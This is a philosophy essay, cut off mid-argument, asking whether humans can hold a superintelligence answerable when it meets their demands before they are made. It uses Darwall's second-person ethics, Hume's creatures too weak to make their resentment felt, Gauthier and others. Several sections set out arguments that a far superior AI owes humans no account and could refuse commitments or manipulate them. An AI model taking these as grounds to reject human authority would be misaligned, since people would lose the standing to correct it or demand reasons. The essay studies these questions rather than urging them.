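# Whether Humans Can Still Make Demands of a Superintelligence That Settles Every Demand in Advance

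## What it is to have standing to demand something

In moral philosophy, standing is the authority to address a demand to someone. A person who makes a demand in this sense claims that the recipient is bound to comply and is answerable if they do not. Standing is separate from power, so a creditor who is too weak to collect a debt still has standing to demand payment, and having a gun does not give a robber standing to demand money. In *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), the American philosopher Stephen Darwall bases a theory of morality on this authority. He argues that moral obligations are what people have the authority to demand of one another, and that all persons share that authority equally.

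Philosophers developed these ideas for dealings between humans. They are harder to apply when one party is a superintelligence, an artificial agent far more capable than any human at predicting, planning and acting. Such an agent might foresee every demand a person would make of it and meet each one before she made it. Whether people would have and keep standing to make demands of it depends largely on what standing is.

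### Someone is standing on your foot

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, starts with a case in which someone has stepped on your foot and you want to give him a reason to get off. You might get him to see that you are in pain. If he sympathises, he will see your pain as a bad state of the world, and think that anyone who can end it has some reason to. He happens to be well placed to do so. Philosophers call such a reason agent-neutral because you can state it without mentioning whose reason it is. You could give him this reason without speaking, for example by wincing.

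Or you might demand that he move. You could do this as the person whose foot he is standing on, claiming a right against him, as a member of a moral community that holds its members to a rule against standing on people's feet, or as both. He can accept the reason your demand gives him only if he accepts your authority to make it. He must then also accept that you have grounds for complaint if he stays where he is. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, meaning one that exists only because someone has the authority to demand the act from the agent.

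The example includes another man, who matters a great deal when the other party is a superintelligence. He never steps on anyone's feet, and he treats the rule against it as the weightiest reason there is. But he denies that anyone is entitled to demand that he follow it, and he thinks he answers to no one, not even God, for whether he does. Darwall holds that this man does not respect other people as persons, because he sees no authority in them. The man also cannot consistently think he has a moral obligation, because Darwall considers an obligation for which one answers to no one conceptually impossible.

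Korsgaard (2007) says in *Autonomy and the Second Person Within* that people can have duties to look after the environment or works of art in their keeping without owing those duties to the forest or the painting. A superintelligence could treat humans as a good curator treats a collection, behaving faultlessly while denying that anyone could demand this of it.

### Demands, requests, advice and threats

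Lewis (2018), in *The Discretionary Normativity of Requests*, sorts the ways one person gives another a reason by whether the speaker creates the reason and whether it is obligatory. Someone who makes a request creates a reason that the hearer may decline, while someone who issues a command creates an obligatory one. Someone who makes a demand presses an obligation the hearer already had. Someone who merely passes on a fact neither creates a reason nor presses an obligation.

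In one of his examples, Sioned wants her friend Ffion to run her election campaign. Ffion knows this but has not offered. When Sioned asks, Ffion learns nothing new, but she gains a reason to run the campaign, though she may still decline. Bronwen, a bus mechanic, has told her apprentice to change the oils on a bus, and a few hours later she notices that the apprentice has not started. When she asks again, however kindly, she is making a demand, because the job was already the apprentice's to do and Bronwen is now holding her to it.

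Lewis stipulates these definitions, and Darwall uses "demand" more loosely, so that it also covers a sergeant's order to do ten push-ups. The difference matters for anticipation, because nobody can obey an order before someone gives it, but a debtor can pay before the creditor asks, since the debt already exists. *On the normative impact of demanding, a hohfeldian interpretation* (Nascimento, 2025) argues that the creditor's position is special because the debtor has a duty directed to him. Some moral and religious systems hold that the rich must be charitable to the poor, but the poor may still only ask or beg for charity, not demand it as a creditor demands payment.

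An adviser tries to change what a person believes about his reasons, and she need not assume that he can see those reasons for himself. She can tell him that he should take his medicine and add "trust me". But someone who makes a demand holds the other person responsible, which makes little sense unless he can recognise her authority to make the demand, act on it for that reason, and hold himself responsible. Darwall calls this capacity second-personal competence.

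Good advice also gives the adviser no authority. Stern (2014), in *Darwall on Second-Personal Ethics*, reports Darwall's example of an expert in Chinese cooking. You will make a better meal if you follow his advice, but he cannot insist that you follow it. Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, quotes the political philosopher David Estlund's retort to experts who expect obedience: "You may be correct, but what makes you boss?" If the retort is sound, a superintelligence that might be the best adviser anyone ever had would not be entitled to give anyone orders on that basis alone.

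Threats are harder to separate from demands, because people who hold others responsible often back their demands with penalties. Owens, in *What is the Problem with Authority*, analyses a robber's order to a cashier as a request backed by a threat. Darwall returns to his sergeant, who sees signs of disobedience and reminds the private that she can put him in detention. If she has the authority, her reminder gives notice of a sanction, which is part of holding him responsible. If she lacks it, the same reminder is coercion. In terms Darwall borrows from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, the sergeant obligates the private if she has authority and merely obliges him if she doesn't.

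So a penalty is neither sufficient nor necessary to make an order a valid demand. Humans may well have no way to threaten a superintelligence. On this analysis, they would then lack leverage, but whether they have standing would remain an open question.

### Four notions that define one another

Darwall states his theory through four notions. For any two agents, A and B:

- A has practical authority over B if and only if B has a second-personal reason to comply with A's valid demands and is responsible to A for complying.
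- B is responsible to A if and only if A has the authority to make some valid demand of B, and so to give B a second-personal reason to comply.
- A's demand on B is valid when it lies within A's practical authority over B, so that B has a second-personal reason to comply and some responsibility to A for doing so.
- A second-personal reason is one that consists in, or derives from, a valid demand by someone with practical authority over the agent, who is accountable for complying.

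The four notions are defined in terms of one another, and this circularity is Darwall's thesis. In his chapter *Authority and second-personal reasons for acting* (2010), he holds that each notion entails the other three, and that no proposition that leaves out all four can entail any of them.

Facts about good outcomes don't establish any of the four. When a man is standing on your foot, your pain is bad, and the world would be better without it. More facts like these would strengthen his reason to move, but they would equally be reasons for any bystander to push him off. However many there are, they don't show that he must answer to you if he stays. Darwall makes the same point about punishment. Its deterrent effect is a reason to want the authority to punish, but it is the wrong kind of reason for thinking that anyone has that authority.

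The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the main challenge. He holds that the normal way to justify someone's authority over you is to show that you would better follow the reasons you already have by accepting her directives. This seems to derive authority from something outside the circle. Darwall replies, in his interview with Marshall in *From the second person*, that Raz has shown only that treating her as an authority would be desirable. Whether she is one is a separate question, as with the cook.

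None of this rules out consequentialism, the family of views on which right and wrong depend on results. A consequentialist can argue that people have the authority to demand that others follow whichever rules produce the best results. But she has to start from that authority and cannot derive it from the results.

David Enoch, whose work Brian Bix reviews in Jotwell, doubts that second-personal reasons are so special. He argues that even requests and commands seem only to trigger conditional reasons people already had, much as a price rise triggers a reason to buy less. Another doubt seems more serious for this report. The reviewer of Darwall's 2006 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews asks what mistake an agent would make by never entering into second-personal relations. Perhaps it would just be another form of rational agent, no more defective for this than a red oak is for not moving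 about or feeling. That worry is rather theoretical for human beings, who constantly blame and resent one another, but less so for a machine.

### Mara's orchard

Suppose a superintelligence diverts a river to save a town and floods an orchard owned by a woman named Mara. It predicts what she would demand, and before she knows of the flood, it gives her the 40,000 dollars she would have claimed and the explanation she would have asked for.

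Mara could have demanded the agent's reasons, including why it chose her land and whether there was another way. She could also have demanded redress, meaning what a wronged person may claim from the wrongdoer, such as apology, compensation or restoration. An agent can satisfy either demand and ignore the other, for example by paying her in full without telling her anything. It might also owe her an explanation even if it did no wrong, and it quite possibly did none, given what would otherwise have happened to the town. Being answerable to Mara means owing her an account of one's reasons and, after a wrong, acknowledgment and repair.

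On Darwall's account, anyone may blame a wrongdoer as a member of the moral community, but only the injured person has the standing to claim compensation or waive it. He illustrates this to Marshall with the two cases against O. J. Simpson. The People of the State of California brought the criminal charge, while one victim's estate and the other's parents brought the civil suit. Mara's neighbours could likewise condemn the flooding, but only Mara could demand compensation from the agent or waive it.

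How far outsiders' standing goes is disputable. The review of Margaret Gilbert's *Rights and Demands* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes strangers in a German park who used to correct the reviewer's mother on how to raise her toddlers. They evidently thought they had standing to demand that she do her duty, although nobody would say she owed it to them.

Asking whether Mara keeps her standing can mean asking whether she has the authority (status), whether the other party acknowledges it (recognition), or whether she can use it to some effect (exercise). In many historical cases, people had some of these without the others. As Stern reads Darwall, slave owners had an obligation not to keep slaves because there were people who could legitimately have demanded it of them, whatever their society in fact demanded. So enslaved people had the status, even though slave owners refused to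 recognise it and left them little chance to exercise it. *The Social-Relational View of Recognition Respect* (Humphries, 2021) contrasts this kind of recognition, which is respect for a person's authority, with the respect that people earn through merit.

A demand can also go unexercised because the other party is already going to meet it. Nascimento distinguishes having a demand, which is a position one holds, from demanding, which is something one does. In his example, someone has already decided to do his duty to another person, and both of them know it. She still has the demand, but making it would be completely out of place. Mara's position is similar, except that the agent has already acted, and did so before she knew there was anything to demand.

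Gilbert (2025), in *Rights and Demands*, treats a duty to someone as the same thing as that person's standing to demand the act. If so, Mara's standing to demand the 40,000 dollars ended when the money arrived, as any creditor's does. This leaves open whether she is still someone the agent must answer to.

"Anticipation" is a loose word for what the agent did, which was to settle Mara's demands early. It could instead have removed the reason for them, say by cutting the new channel further upstream so that the orchard stayed dry and Mara had no loss to redress. Or it could have manipulated Mara for months beforehand, until she no longer wanted to ask for anything. Hardly anyone would defend manipulation, so it comes up in the dispute only where an argument depends on it. Early settlement is the difficult case because nothing seems wrong with it, since people are generally pleased when a debtor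 pays without a reminder.

Each of these depends on prediction, but a demand involves a different kind of expectation. Darwall tells Marshall that once he has accepted an interviewer's invitation, the interviewer can send him questions with "the expectation (not just the prediction)" that he will answer. A creditor can expect payment in this sense from a debtor she is fairly sure will leave town without paying. The superintelligence predicts very accurately what Mara would expect of it, but it does not follow that it has received a demand from her or that it regards itself as bound by one.

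Philosophers can disagree about whether Mara has standing against such an agent at all and, if she does, whether the agent takes it away by meeting her demands before she can make them.

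## The view that standing does not depend on capability

Darwall would say that Mara has standing against the superintelligence, however much more capable it is than she is. His argument starts from the premise that anyone who makes a demand of another person takes for granted that the two have equal basic authority, even when one outranks the other.

### From an order to a shared authority

Darwall builds his argument on an order to a subordinate, which looks like the least favorable case for this claim. When a sergeant orders a private to do ten push-ups, only she has standing to give the other orders. She may well think that her order presupposes only this difference in rank.

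But by giving the order, the sergeant also holds the private responsible for carrying it out, so she must think he would be to blame if he refused without an excuse. Darwall takes the content of blame to be "You are to blame (as you should be able to see yourself)". Such blame makes sense only if the private can judge his refusal from a point of view he shares with the sergeant and reach the same verdict. If he can, he can make her demand of himself. His authority to do that doesn't come from rank, since he has no rank over anyone here. Darwall argues that the sergeant has this authority too, and that her special authority to give orders ultimately rests on it.

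A sergeant can distinguish between giving a private notice of detention and coercing him with it only if she supposes that bullying him would violate a standing he has regardless of rank. A driver who puts a car into reverse has no such distinction to draw, because the car has no standing to violate.

Korsgaard accepts this much, and writes that the officer commands the soldier "as a person who happens to be a soldier". Both can see from a shared point of view that the soldier's place in the ranks gives him a reason to obey. This limits what the officer can reasonably order, because the soldier's obedience has to be consistent with his dignity as a free and rational being.

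Intelligence above a certain minimum makes no difference to standing. The private needs second-personal competence. Even a sergeant who could plan a whole campaign in a second would have to assume that the private had this competence in order to command him rather than operate him like a crane.

### God's commands and Fichte's summons

Darwall takes the main step of the argument from Samuel Pufendorf, a seventeenth-century German jurist who would probably have rejected the conclusion. As Stern explains in *Divine Commands and Secular Demands* (2014), Pufendorf held that nothing is morally right or wrong until God's will makes it so. But he also wanted to distinguish having an obligation to God from merely fearing him. Someone who is only afraid wants to avoid punishment, whereas someone with an obligation can censure himself for disobeying.

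Darwall uses the name "Pufendorf's point" for the claim that people can be accountable to someone else only if they can hold themselves accountable. He thinks it undermines Pufendorf's own hierarchy. A God who addresses commands to people, rather than simply moving them about, must treat them as able to judge themselves, and Darwall argues that people who can do this also have the authority to hold one another to account. No gap in power could be wider than the one between God and his creatures, so if the argument works there, a superintelligence's advantage over Mara should make no difference to it.

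The other root is in the German philosopher J. G. Fichte's *Foundations of Natural Right* (1796). According to Darwall's essay on Fichte in *Grazer Philosophische Studien* (2014), an agent whom nobody has ever addressed attends to the world in front of it, considering which states of affairs it could bring about, how desirable they are and what it would have to give up for them. Its own freedom matters to it only as one more fact about what it can get done. When another agent summons it, by calling on it to act, it can take up the summons only by thinking of both itself and the caller as free agents. This is because Fichte holds that a summons does not produce a response as a cause produces an effect, and that the one summoned is "to determine itself in consequence of the summons".

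Someone who makes a demand calls on the hearer to act, even if only to make up her own mind, whereas someone who merely points out that an action would do some good calls on her, at most, to believe something. The person making the demand claims the authority to give her a reason she would not otherwise have had, and Darwall argues that this presupposes a more basic authority that they both share.

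Darwall prefers Fichte to Kant on rights. Kant wrote that "right and authorization to use coercion … mean one and the same thing". On that analysis, Mara's right against interference is her justification for using force to prevent it, but she has no force that would work on a superintelligence. Darwall objects that such a right implies only that she would do no wrong by resisting. It would not in itself give the other party a reason to leave her alone. He reads Fichte as holding that the proper way to acknowledge someone's right is to comply with it freely, so the right does not depend on its holder's power to enforce it.

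### Authority that the other party can accept

If people can be responsible only for what they can hold themselves to, then what anyone can validly demand of them is limited. Under what Darwall calls the "reasonable acceptance" condition, a second-personal reason exists only if the person it applies to can reasonably be expected to accept both the reason and the authority behind it. He concludes that anyone who claims authority over other people must be able to justify that authority to them in a way consistent with their equal standing.

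Actual acceptance is neither necessary nor sufficient for a demand to be legitimate. For Darwall, reasonable people respect others as equals and give due weight to their legitimate demands, so a bully cannot escape a demand by refusing to recognise it. Acceptance must also be free. A superintelligence might be able to talk Mara into accepting almost anything, but that would not show that she could reasonably be expected to accept it.

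Suppose the superintelligence orders her to leave the orchard by noon, before the water comes. Its calculations about the river may be far beyond her, but this does not invalidate the order, just as the private need not know what the push-ups are for. The order is valid only if she can accept its authority to give it. She probably could if she and her neighbours had put it in charge of evacuations under rules they could change. If its only credential is that it is always right about rivers, then, like Darwall's expert cook, it can give her excellent advice but has no authority to order her out. It might instead claim the right to command her because its mind is so much greater than hers. On Darwall's view, she could not reasonably be expected to accept that justification, because it denies the equal standing that any justification has to respect.

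The condition also applies to Mara when she demands an explanation or compensation. She has to assume that the superintelligence can recognise her demand and hold itself to it, and whether any machine could do so is disputed. If it can, its greater ability is no better a reason for rejecting her authority than it was for claiming authority over her. It could no doubt out-argue her, but a barrister who can out-argue his creditors still owes them money. Her demands have to be reasonable too. She could hardly insist that it should have let the town drown to save her trees, because the people in the town could not reasonably be expected to accept that.

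### An agent that never demands anything

The sergeant has to grant the private's standing because she gives him an order. The superintelligence that flooded the orchard never gave Mara an order or made any other demand of her. It predicted what she would want, moved the river and paid her. It can therefore deny that she has any authority over it without contradicting anything it presupposed in dealing with her.

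Korsgaard raises the general form of this problem when she asks what Darwall can say about someone who never resents anything and never holds anybody responsible, herself included. Darwall points to the psychological pressure on people to see one another as answerable, and notes that even Stalin felt resentment and rationalised. But he concedes that such pressures do not make it incoherent to avoid making demands. A machine would not necessarily be subject to these pressures.

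Korsgaard's own solution is that every reflective agent already has a "second person within". When someone notices an impulse and asks whether to act on it, she gives herself a law and is accountable to herself for keeping it. This might be true even of a superintelligence that only serves, if it reflects in this way. But Korsgaard admits that this inner relation alone shows only that I owe it to myself to treat you in a certain way, not that I owe it to you. An agent that recognized only the duty to itself would be like Darwall's man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet but thinks he isn't accountable to them for doing so.

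Darwall's main reply is that second-personal reasons exist even if no one takes up the standpoint from which they can be seen. In a passage Korsgaard quotes, he says that "not even universal disrespect can destroy the dignity of free and rational persons". In the essay on Fichte, he also argues that a right gives others a reason before anyone claims it. If you consent to my stepping on your foot, I have less reason not to. So your right, before you waived it, must already have given me a reason, even if you had said nothing. By the same argument, if Mara has a right that others not flood her land, they have a reason not to flood it even if she says nothing.

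Schaber (2014), in *Demanding Something*, doubts Darwall's view that a demand can address someone even when nobody has made it. When a head of department tells a colleague to act as an examiner on Tuesday, her demand creates a duty he did not have before, whereas the duty not to torture people exists without any demand. The waiver argument seems a good answer for someone who already grants the right, since it shows that the reason depends on what the right-holder has authority to do. It would not persuade an agent that denied the right. Mara may therefore have the status, yet the superintelligence can refuse to recognise it without contradicting itself.

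Fichte suggests a way to close this gap, because an agent enters the relation simply by being summoned. Darwall holds that someone who has heard a demand cannot avoid taking it up when both parties know she has heard it. If Mara asked the superintelligence why it chose her orchard, it would be dealing with a person addressing it. But an agent that settles every demand in advance gives her no occasion to ask. Because it neither makes nor receives demands, it never enters the second-person standpoint.

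Hanisch (2014), in *Self-Constitution and Other-Constitution*, tries to show that no agent living among others can avoid making claims on them. Even someone walking to a friend's house relies on other people not to interfere, and Hanisch holds that this depends on norms they maintain together. He considers a society of hermits who never help or speak to one another. Each must still claim non-interference from the others and regard them as able to grant it, so the hermits address one another even without speaking.

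The obvious reply is that an agent could treat people like the weather, as something to predict and plan around. Hanisch answers with Saul Kripke's interpretation of Wittgenstein, which holds that nobody can follow a rule except as a member of a community of rule-followers. He acknowledges that this is contested and that his argument depends on it. The answer seems weaker still for a superintelligence. Hanisch thinks it psychologically implausible that a human would see others merely as predictable objects, but an agent that could foresee nearly everything people did might find it natural. And if it needed a community of rule-followers, other artificial agents could perhaps form one.

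In practice, an agent would have to be very restrained to avoid making demands. If it were diverting a river, for example, it would want people to keep off the embankments. It could pursue this without making a demand by putting up a fence, or by announcing that the water would be three metres deep by noon and letting people decide what to do. But if it told people that they must stay away and blamed those who did not, it would be making a demand, and would be in the sergeant's position.

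### Why more ability brings no more authority

Darwall attributes authority to people because they are competent to make and answer demands, and competence comes in degrees. A superintelligence might be better than any human at recognising what others may legitimately demand and at holding itself to those demands. Anyone who says it would still have no more basic authority than Mara has to treat competence as a threshold.

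John Rawls gave the standard model for this in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), where he called such features range properties. For example, all points inside a circle are equally inside it, however far they are from its centre. Rawls thought that moral personality works this way, so everyone who has the required capacities to at least the minimum degree has an equal claim to justice. Hanisch reads Darwall similarly and agrees that people who address demands to one another must regard each other as equally past some threshold of capacity, but he doubts that anything much stronger follows.

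A threshold raises the question of why differences above it should not count when differences across it count so much. Darwall's theory offers a better answer than the geometry does. The sergeant has to assume that the private can hold himself to her demand. If he can, she can hold him responsible, and being quicker at it than others would not make him more responsible. Similarly, an oath binds all witnesses equally, however intelligent they are.

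Competence, however, varies with the demand. A ten-year-old can answer for hitting his sister but not for defaulting on a mortgage, and Mara may be like the child with the mortgage in some dealings with a superintelligence. Allen Buchanan's *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009) discusses a related danger in a society where some people use biotechnology to go far beyond present human abilities. Buchanan regards personhood as a threshold and finds it hard to say what further threshold the enhanced might cross to gain a higher moral status. But he recognises that a society organised around their abilities might require more competence for some rights, leaving ordinary adults roughly where children are now.

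Jeff McMahan is less confident that persons have the highest possible standing. In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), he considers beings whose psychological capacities exceed ours by as much as ours exceed those of animals. Most people think that killing a person is worse than killing a dog, partly because of persons' greater capacities. If capacities put persons above dogs, we need to explain why much greater capacities would not put other beings above persons.

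This is a serious challenge to the idea that everyone above the line matters equally, but it doesn't obviously affect who can make demands. McMahan is mainly concerned with how strong a justification it takes to harm or sacrifice someone. A superintelligence might have a better claim than Mara to the last place in a lifeboat and still owe her an explanation for flooding her orchard. A dog has no authority to demand an explanation, because it cannot hold itself or anyone else to a demand, but Mara can do both. For humans to be in the dog's position, superintelligences would need some form of answerability among themselves that humans could not take part in, and it is hard to say what that would be. Even if it existed, it would not cancel the kind humans do take part in. Adults sign contracts that a ten-year-old cannot understand, but they still have to answer to him when they break a promise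 to take him swimming.

### Whether equality follows

Even if an agent does give orders, it might accept everything Darwall says about its subordinates' competence and still reject his conclusion. *Moral reasons of our own* (Lerm, 2015) endorses the philosopher Gary Watson's objection that Darwall's premises do not entail equal accountability. The sergeant has to assume that the private can hold himself to her demands, but it does not immediately follow that he can make demands of her.

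Darwall (2013), in *Bipolar Obligation*, distinguishes the victim's standing to press or waive a claim, which he calls individual authority, from the standing to blame, which he calls representative authority. Everyone, including the wrongdoer, has representative authority as a member of the moral community. If the private blames himself with this authority, he can also use it to blame others, including the sergeant if she beats him.

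This repairs the argument but weakens Mara's position. Darwall holds that individual authority cannot exist without representative authority, but he allows that some wrongs, such as wantonly destroying something beautiful, could wrong nobody in particular. Representative authority alone would therefore let Mara blame the superintelligence alongside her neighbours, without giving her personal standing to claim or waive the 40,000 dollars. The sergeant's case supports at least one individual claim, the private's not to be bullied, but a claim to an orchard needs further argument about property.

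Korsgaard approaches the problem differently. She imagines a commander and a soldier who both believe that rank is simply a fact about the world, one that gives inferiors reason to obey superiors and makes the soldier accountable. The commander gives orders and the soldier obeys without difficulty, though neither supposes that they are equals. People and a superintelligence could come to think of capability in the same way. Darwall can reply that the pair are assuming accountability, one of the four notions he is trying to explain, and that their agreement doesn't make the arrangement one the soldier could reasonably be expected to accept. But this reply depends on the reasonable acceptance condition, which already requires respect for people as equals, so someone who doubts that orders presuppose equality will doubt that condition too.

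Stern objects to the step from self-blame to authority. He accepts that people who regard an authority as legitimate must think themselves blameworthy if they disobey it. But a lawgiver creates new reasons, while people who blame someone are responding to a failure to act on existing ones. Only the sergeant can order push-ups, but any soldier in the platoon can blame another for ignoring the order. Likewise, a believer in divine commands can say that only God can make God's law, that people may hold one another to it, and that those who break it owe their explanations and apologies to God.

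If a superintelligence took God's place, people would blame themselves and each other for breaking its rules, but nobody could make a rule for it. Darwall might answer that the superintelligence could not distinguish legitimate authority from coercion unless people had some moral standing. Stern accepts that people would need some moral status, but not that this status must include authority. God could have reason not to coerce people because coercion would harm or belittle them, even if they were not entitled to demand that he refrain. A superintelligence could take the same view of Mara.

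Stern seems right that such a hierarchy is coherent, and that Darwall therefore has not refuted it on its own terms. But this does not show that a superintelligence belongs at the top. Defenders of divine command theory appeal to God's absolute goodness as well as his power and knowledge. If a superintelligence could appeal only to power and knowledge, it could enforce its rules and draft them well, but that would not explain why it was entitled to make them.

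More fundamentally, Stern doubts that obligation requires authority at all. Leibniz had complained that Pufendorf's theory was circular, because God's commands can bind people only if he already has a just claim to rule, but on Pufendorf's view nothing is just until God commands it. Stern thinks Darwall faces a similar problem. Something has to distinguish proper self-blame from neurotic self-repression, and the natural suggestion is that the person really has done wrong. But then the wrong comes before anyone's authority to complain of it.

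Stern, reviewing Darwall's later essays, adds a passer-by to the case of the man standing on your foot. The man won't move, you are in agony, and the passer-by could easily help. Your suffering seems enough to oblige the passer-by to help. Darwall could say that you would be entitled to resent the passer-by for walking on, and hence to demand his help. Stern replies that the obligation may consist in the fact that walking on would wrong you, and that any entitlement to demand help would follow from that.

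If Stern is right, a superintelligence could have obligations to people even if Darwall's argument failed completely. But people would not necessarily have the standing to demand that it meet them. Stern thinks his dog's suffering can oblige him to take it to the vet, though the dog cannot hold him to account if he doesn't. Darwall says members of the moral community can make demands on an animal's behalf. Humans with only this kind of protection against a superintelligence would have to rely on someone with standing to make demands for them.

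### Standing that people have to create

Margaret Gilbert accepts that standing to demand is special, but doubts that people have it just by being persons. Kamm, in *A Note on Margaret Gilbert's Rights and Demands*, says her central question is whether one person can acquire the standing to demand an action of another at all. Gilbert answers that people can acquire it through joint commitment. If two people agree to go for a walk together, they commit themselves jointly, and neither can cancel the commitment alone. If one strides off ahead, the other has standing to call her back.

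According to the reviewer of Gilbert's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Gilbert argues directly that joint commitment is one source of this standing. She only conjectures that it is the sole source, and supports this by rejecting some of the alternatives, including considerations from Darwall. If the conjecture is true, Mara has no standing against the superintelligence unless she has entered into a joint commitment with it. If the town had made an agreement with it about managing the river, the townspeople could demand that it keep to the terms. Mara could not make that demand if her orchard lay outside the town and she had no part in the agreement.

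Darwall replies that agreements cannot come before standing. Schmid reports in *Missing the "We" for all those "You's"* (2014) that, for Darwall, people can form a joint commitment only by addressing each other, which already presupposes each other's standing. Schmid accepts this but warns against concluding that a "we" is nothing more than a "you" and an "I". Darwall argues similarly against Fichte's occasional suggestion that people have rights against each other only once they have chosen to live in community. He says their choice could not bind them unless they already had the authority to bind themselves.

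How far this reply goes depends on the distinction between claims and powers, which Darwall himself borrows from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld. A claim against someone entails that they have a duty to the claimant. A power is an ability to change people's claims and duties, for example by making a promise. People who enter an agreement must already have the power to bind themselves, but they need not already have claims on each other. Two strangers might be able to create duties by agreeing to walk together even if neither could demand anything of the other beforehand. Darwall has shown that some standing comes before agreement, but Gilbert can say that it is only the standing to agree. If so, people could make demands of a superintelligence only after it had entered into a commitment with them, and it might see no reason to do that.

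## The view that a far superior agent is not answerable to its inferiors

A superintelligence that had nothing to gain from a commitment with humans might decline to make one and also deny that creatures so much weaker than itself could have any claims against it. The philosopher David Hume argued for something like this in 1751, though he put humans in the stronger position. Some philosophers of religion argue instead from God's nature that nobody, strong or weak, could have a proper complaint against him.

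### Creatures who cannot make their resentment felt

Hume imagines a rational species living among humans that is so inferior in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment, whatever they did to it. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, quotes the passage in full. Hume holds that "the laws of humanity" would bind people to give these creatures "gentle usage", but that justice would not restrain people at all. The creatures could own nothing, since they would keep their possessions only as long as humans let them.

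Hume's reasons come from his view of what justice is for. In *An Enquiry into the Sources of Morals*, he argues that usefulness is at least part of the merit of kindness and the other social virtues. He thinks it is the whole merit of justice, which consists of rules that keep possessions secure. So he looks for conditions in which such rules would be useless. If food were unlimited, nobody would need rules about who owned it, and in a bad enough famine nobody would follow them. A great inequality of power also makes such rules useless. Two neighbours who can burn down each other's barns both gain from a rule against stealing, but a farmer gains nothing from agreeing to one with his hens, which cannot threaten him.

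Hume still favors kindness toward inferiors. In the same book he writes that the only real privilege of a high position is being able to shelter inferiors who entrust themselves to one's protection. He could admire the superintelligence for paying Mara 40,000 dollars without being asked, but he would have to call the payment kindness rather than justice. If the agent flooded her orchard again next spring and paid nothing, she could call that inhumane but not unjust.

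Zagorac doubts that humanity, in Hume's sense of a disinterested concern for others, is enough to protect the weak. It "feels extensive, but acts narrow", because people can sympathise with any creature that suffers but mostly help those close to them. Hume thinks nearly everyone has this concern because it belongs to human nature. The weaker creatures he imagines would at least have human masters, whereas a machine more powerful than humans might have no such concern.

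Zagorac reports a comment by the political philosopher Brian Barry, who pointed out that humans could be in the creatures' place if they met a species with advanced technology. Barry took Hume's position to imply that justice would then immediately cease to apply, even among humans. That seems too strong, since Mara and her neighbours could still damage one another's fences and would therefore still need rules for whatever the superior species left them.

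Annette Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, argues that Hume was really thinking about women when he described creatures much weaker than their masters. His earlier *Treatise* had not made equality of power a condition of justice, but it included a chapter on the duties of chastity and modesty that society imposed on women. The natural next question was whether women were parties to those conventions or whether men had simply made the rules for them. Baier also points out that the creatures' dealings with their masters sound social, because the creatures obey commands and give up possessions. They must also be able to resent their position, even if their resentment has no effect.

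Her main objection is that Hume seems to assume that conventions protect only the people who make them. Children don't make the laws, but adults can agree on laws that give children rights. She suggests reading Hume more charitably, as saying that the weak cannot depend on the conventions of the strong to protect them. His point is then a prediction about how the strong will behave, which no longer rules out the weak having rights but is much harder to dismiss.

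### Partners who need each other

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier made Hume's idea more precise in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He treats morality as constraints that self-interested, rational agents would accept because each does better when all of them comply. Suppose two farmers can each harvest 10 tonnes alone but 30 tonnes together. Cooperating gives them 10 extra tonnes to divide, so they have a reason to agree on terms and keep to them. If a superintelligence can harvest 1,000 tonnes with or without Mara's help, she has nothing to bargain with. Gauthier accepted that, under his theory, a much stronger party has no reason to refrain from coercing a weaker one when coercion is its best option.

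A superintelligence that was better than humans at everything could still gain from cooperating with them. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is scarce. The gain disappears if the stronger party can make copies of itself to do the typing, or can take what it wants without paying. Gauthier's argument for keeping agreements also depends on people being able to tell, at least roughly, who is likely to cheat, so that cheats lose their partners. Mara might have no idea what the superintelligence was planning, even though it could read her extremely well.

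Tomasello (2020), in *The moral psychology of obligation*, traces the sense of obligation to mutual need. He accepts much of Darwall's account but thinks it doesn't explain why anyone cares about being blamed. Some chimpanzees hunt monkeys in groups, but they do not rebuke a partner who hunts badly or feel that they owe him a share of the meat. Early humans came to depend on hunting and gathering together, so a person starved if nobody would work with him. They chose partners who cooperated well, and they protested when a partner behaved badly, which gave him a chance to improve before they dropped him.

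Tomasello (2018), in *Precís of a natural history of human morality*, tentatively dates this change to about 400,000 years ago. Each partner could see that the hunt needed both of them and that they could in principle swap roles, one chasing the antelope and the other spearing it. Tomasello thinks this led them to regard each other as equally deserving. Later, as groups grew and competed, people extended these attitudes to strangers who shared their culture.

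A superintelligence would fit neither part of this story. Mara couldn't starve it by refusing to work with it, and the two of them could hardly swap roles. But a history of why humans care about claims does not settle who has them. People presumably first counted things they could eat or trade, yet arithmetic applies equally to galaxies. Tomasello says only that people "may or may not" apply these attitudes to outsiders and animals. His account better supports Hume's prediction, since an agent that never needed partners would not have acquired this reason to mind when someone protests. It might still have acquired another, for instance from the way it was built.

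### Blame that has no effect

Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, apply a similar thought to present-day machines and the organisations behind them. They see responsibility as a skill, more like mountain biking than lactose intolerance, which people keep up partly because others blame and resent them when they do harm. In one of their examples, a clinician misses a diagnosis and cannot say why, even in hindsight. Her patient still knows who must answer for the mistake, and his sense of betrayal may make her more careful or more willing to check her guesses with a colleague. This works because she is vulnerable to him too, with a reputation to lose and a capacity for shame. They call the absence of any party vulnerable in this way the vulnerability gap.

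They also describe an airline desk agent facing a passenger whose bag has gone missing. The passenger's anger can hurt her, but an automated system has decided where the bag goes and she can do almost nothing about it, so both of them know it would be unfair to blame her. Mara's situation is the reverse, because the superintelligence could do almost anything about her orchard but her anger would not hurt it.

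Even if the point of blame is to make people more responsible, blaming an invulnerable agent can be worthwhile, because the agent may still respond to complaints. People have good reason to appeal to a judge who reads every appeal and reverses herself whenever one exposes a mistake, even if nobody can dismiss or embarrass her. Humans often take complaints seriously out of shame or fear, but a complaint only needs an addressee who can see that it is right and act on it.

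Vallor and Vierkant deny that today's machines can do this, because they think the machines have no grasp of moral reasons. Their argument therefore would not apply in the same way to a superintelligence that understood moral reasons. They would probably still find something missing, since they believe that moral address between people who are vulnerable to each other also builds trust and solidarity. The judge's litigants may well go without that, but that doesn't show that she owes them no answer.

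### A character that cannot change

Hunt (2023), in *It Cannot Be Fitting to Blame God*, argues from the character of the one who receives the complaint. In outline:

- God's ethical character cannot change.
- If someone's ethical character cannot change, it cannot be fitting to blame them.
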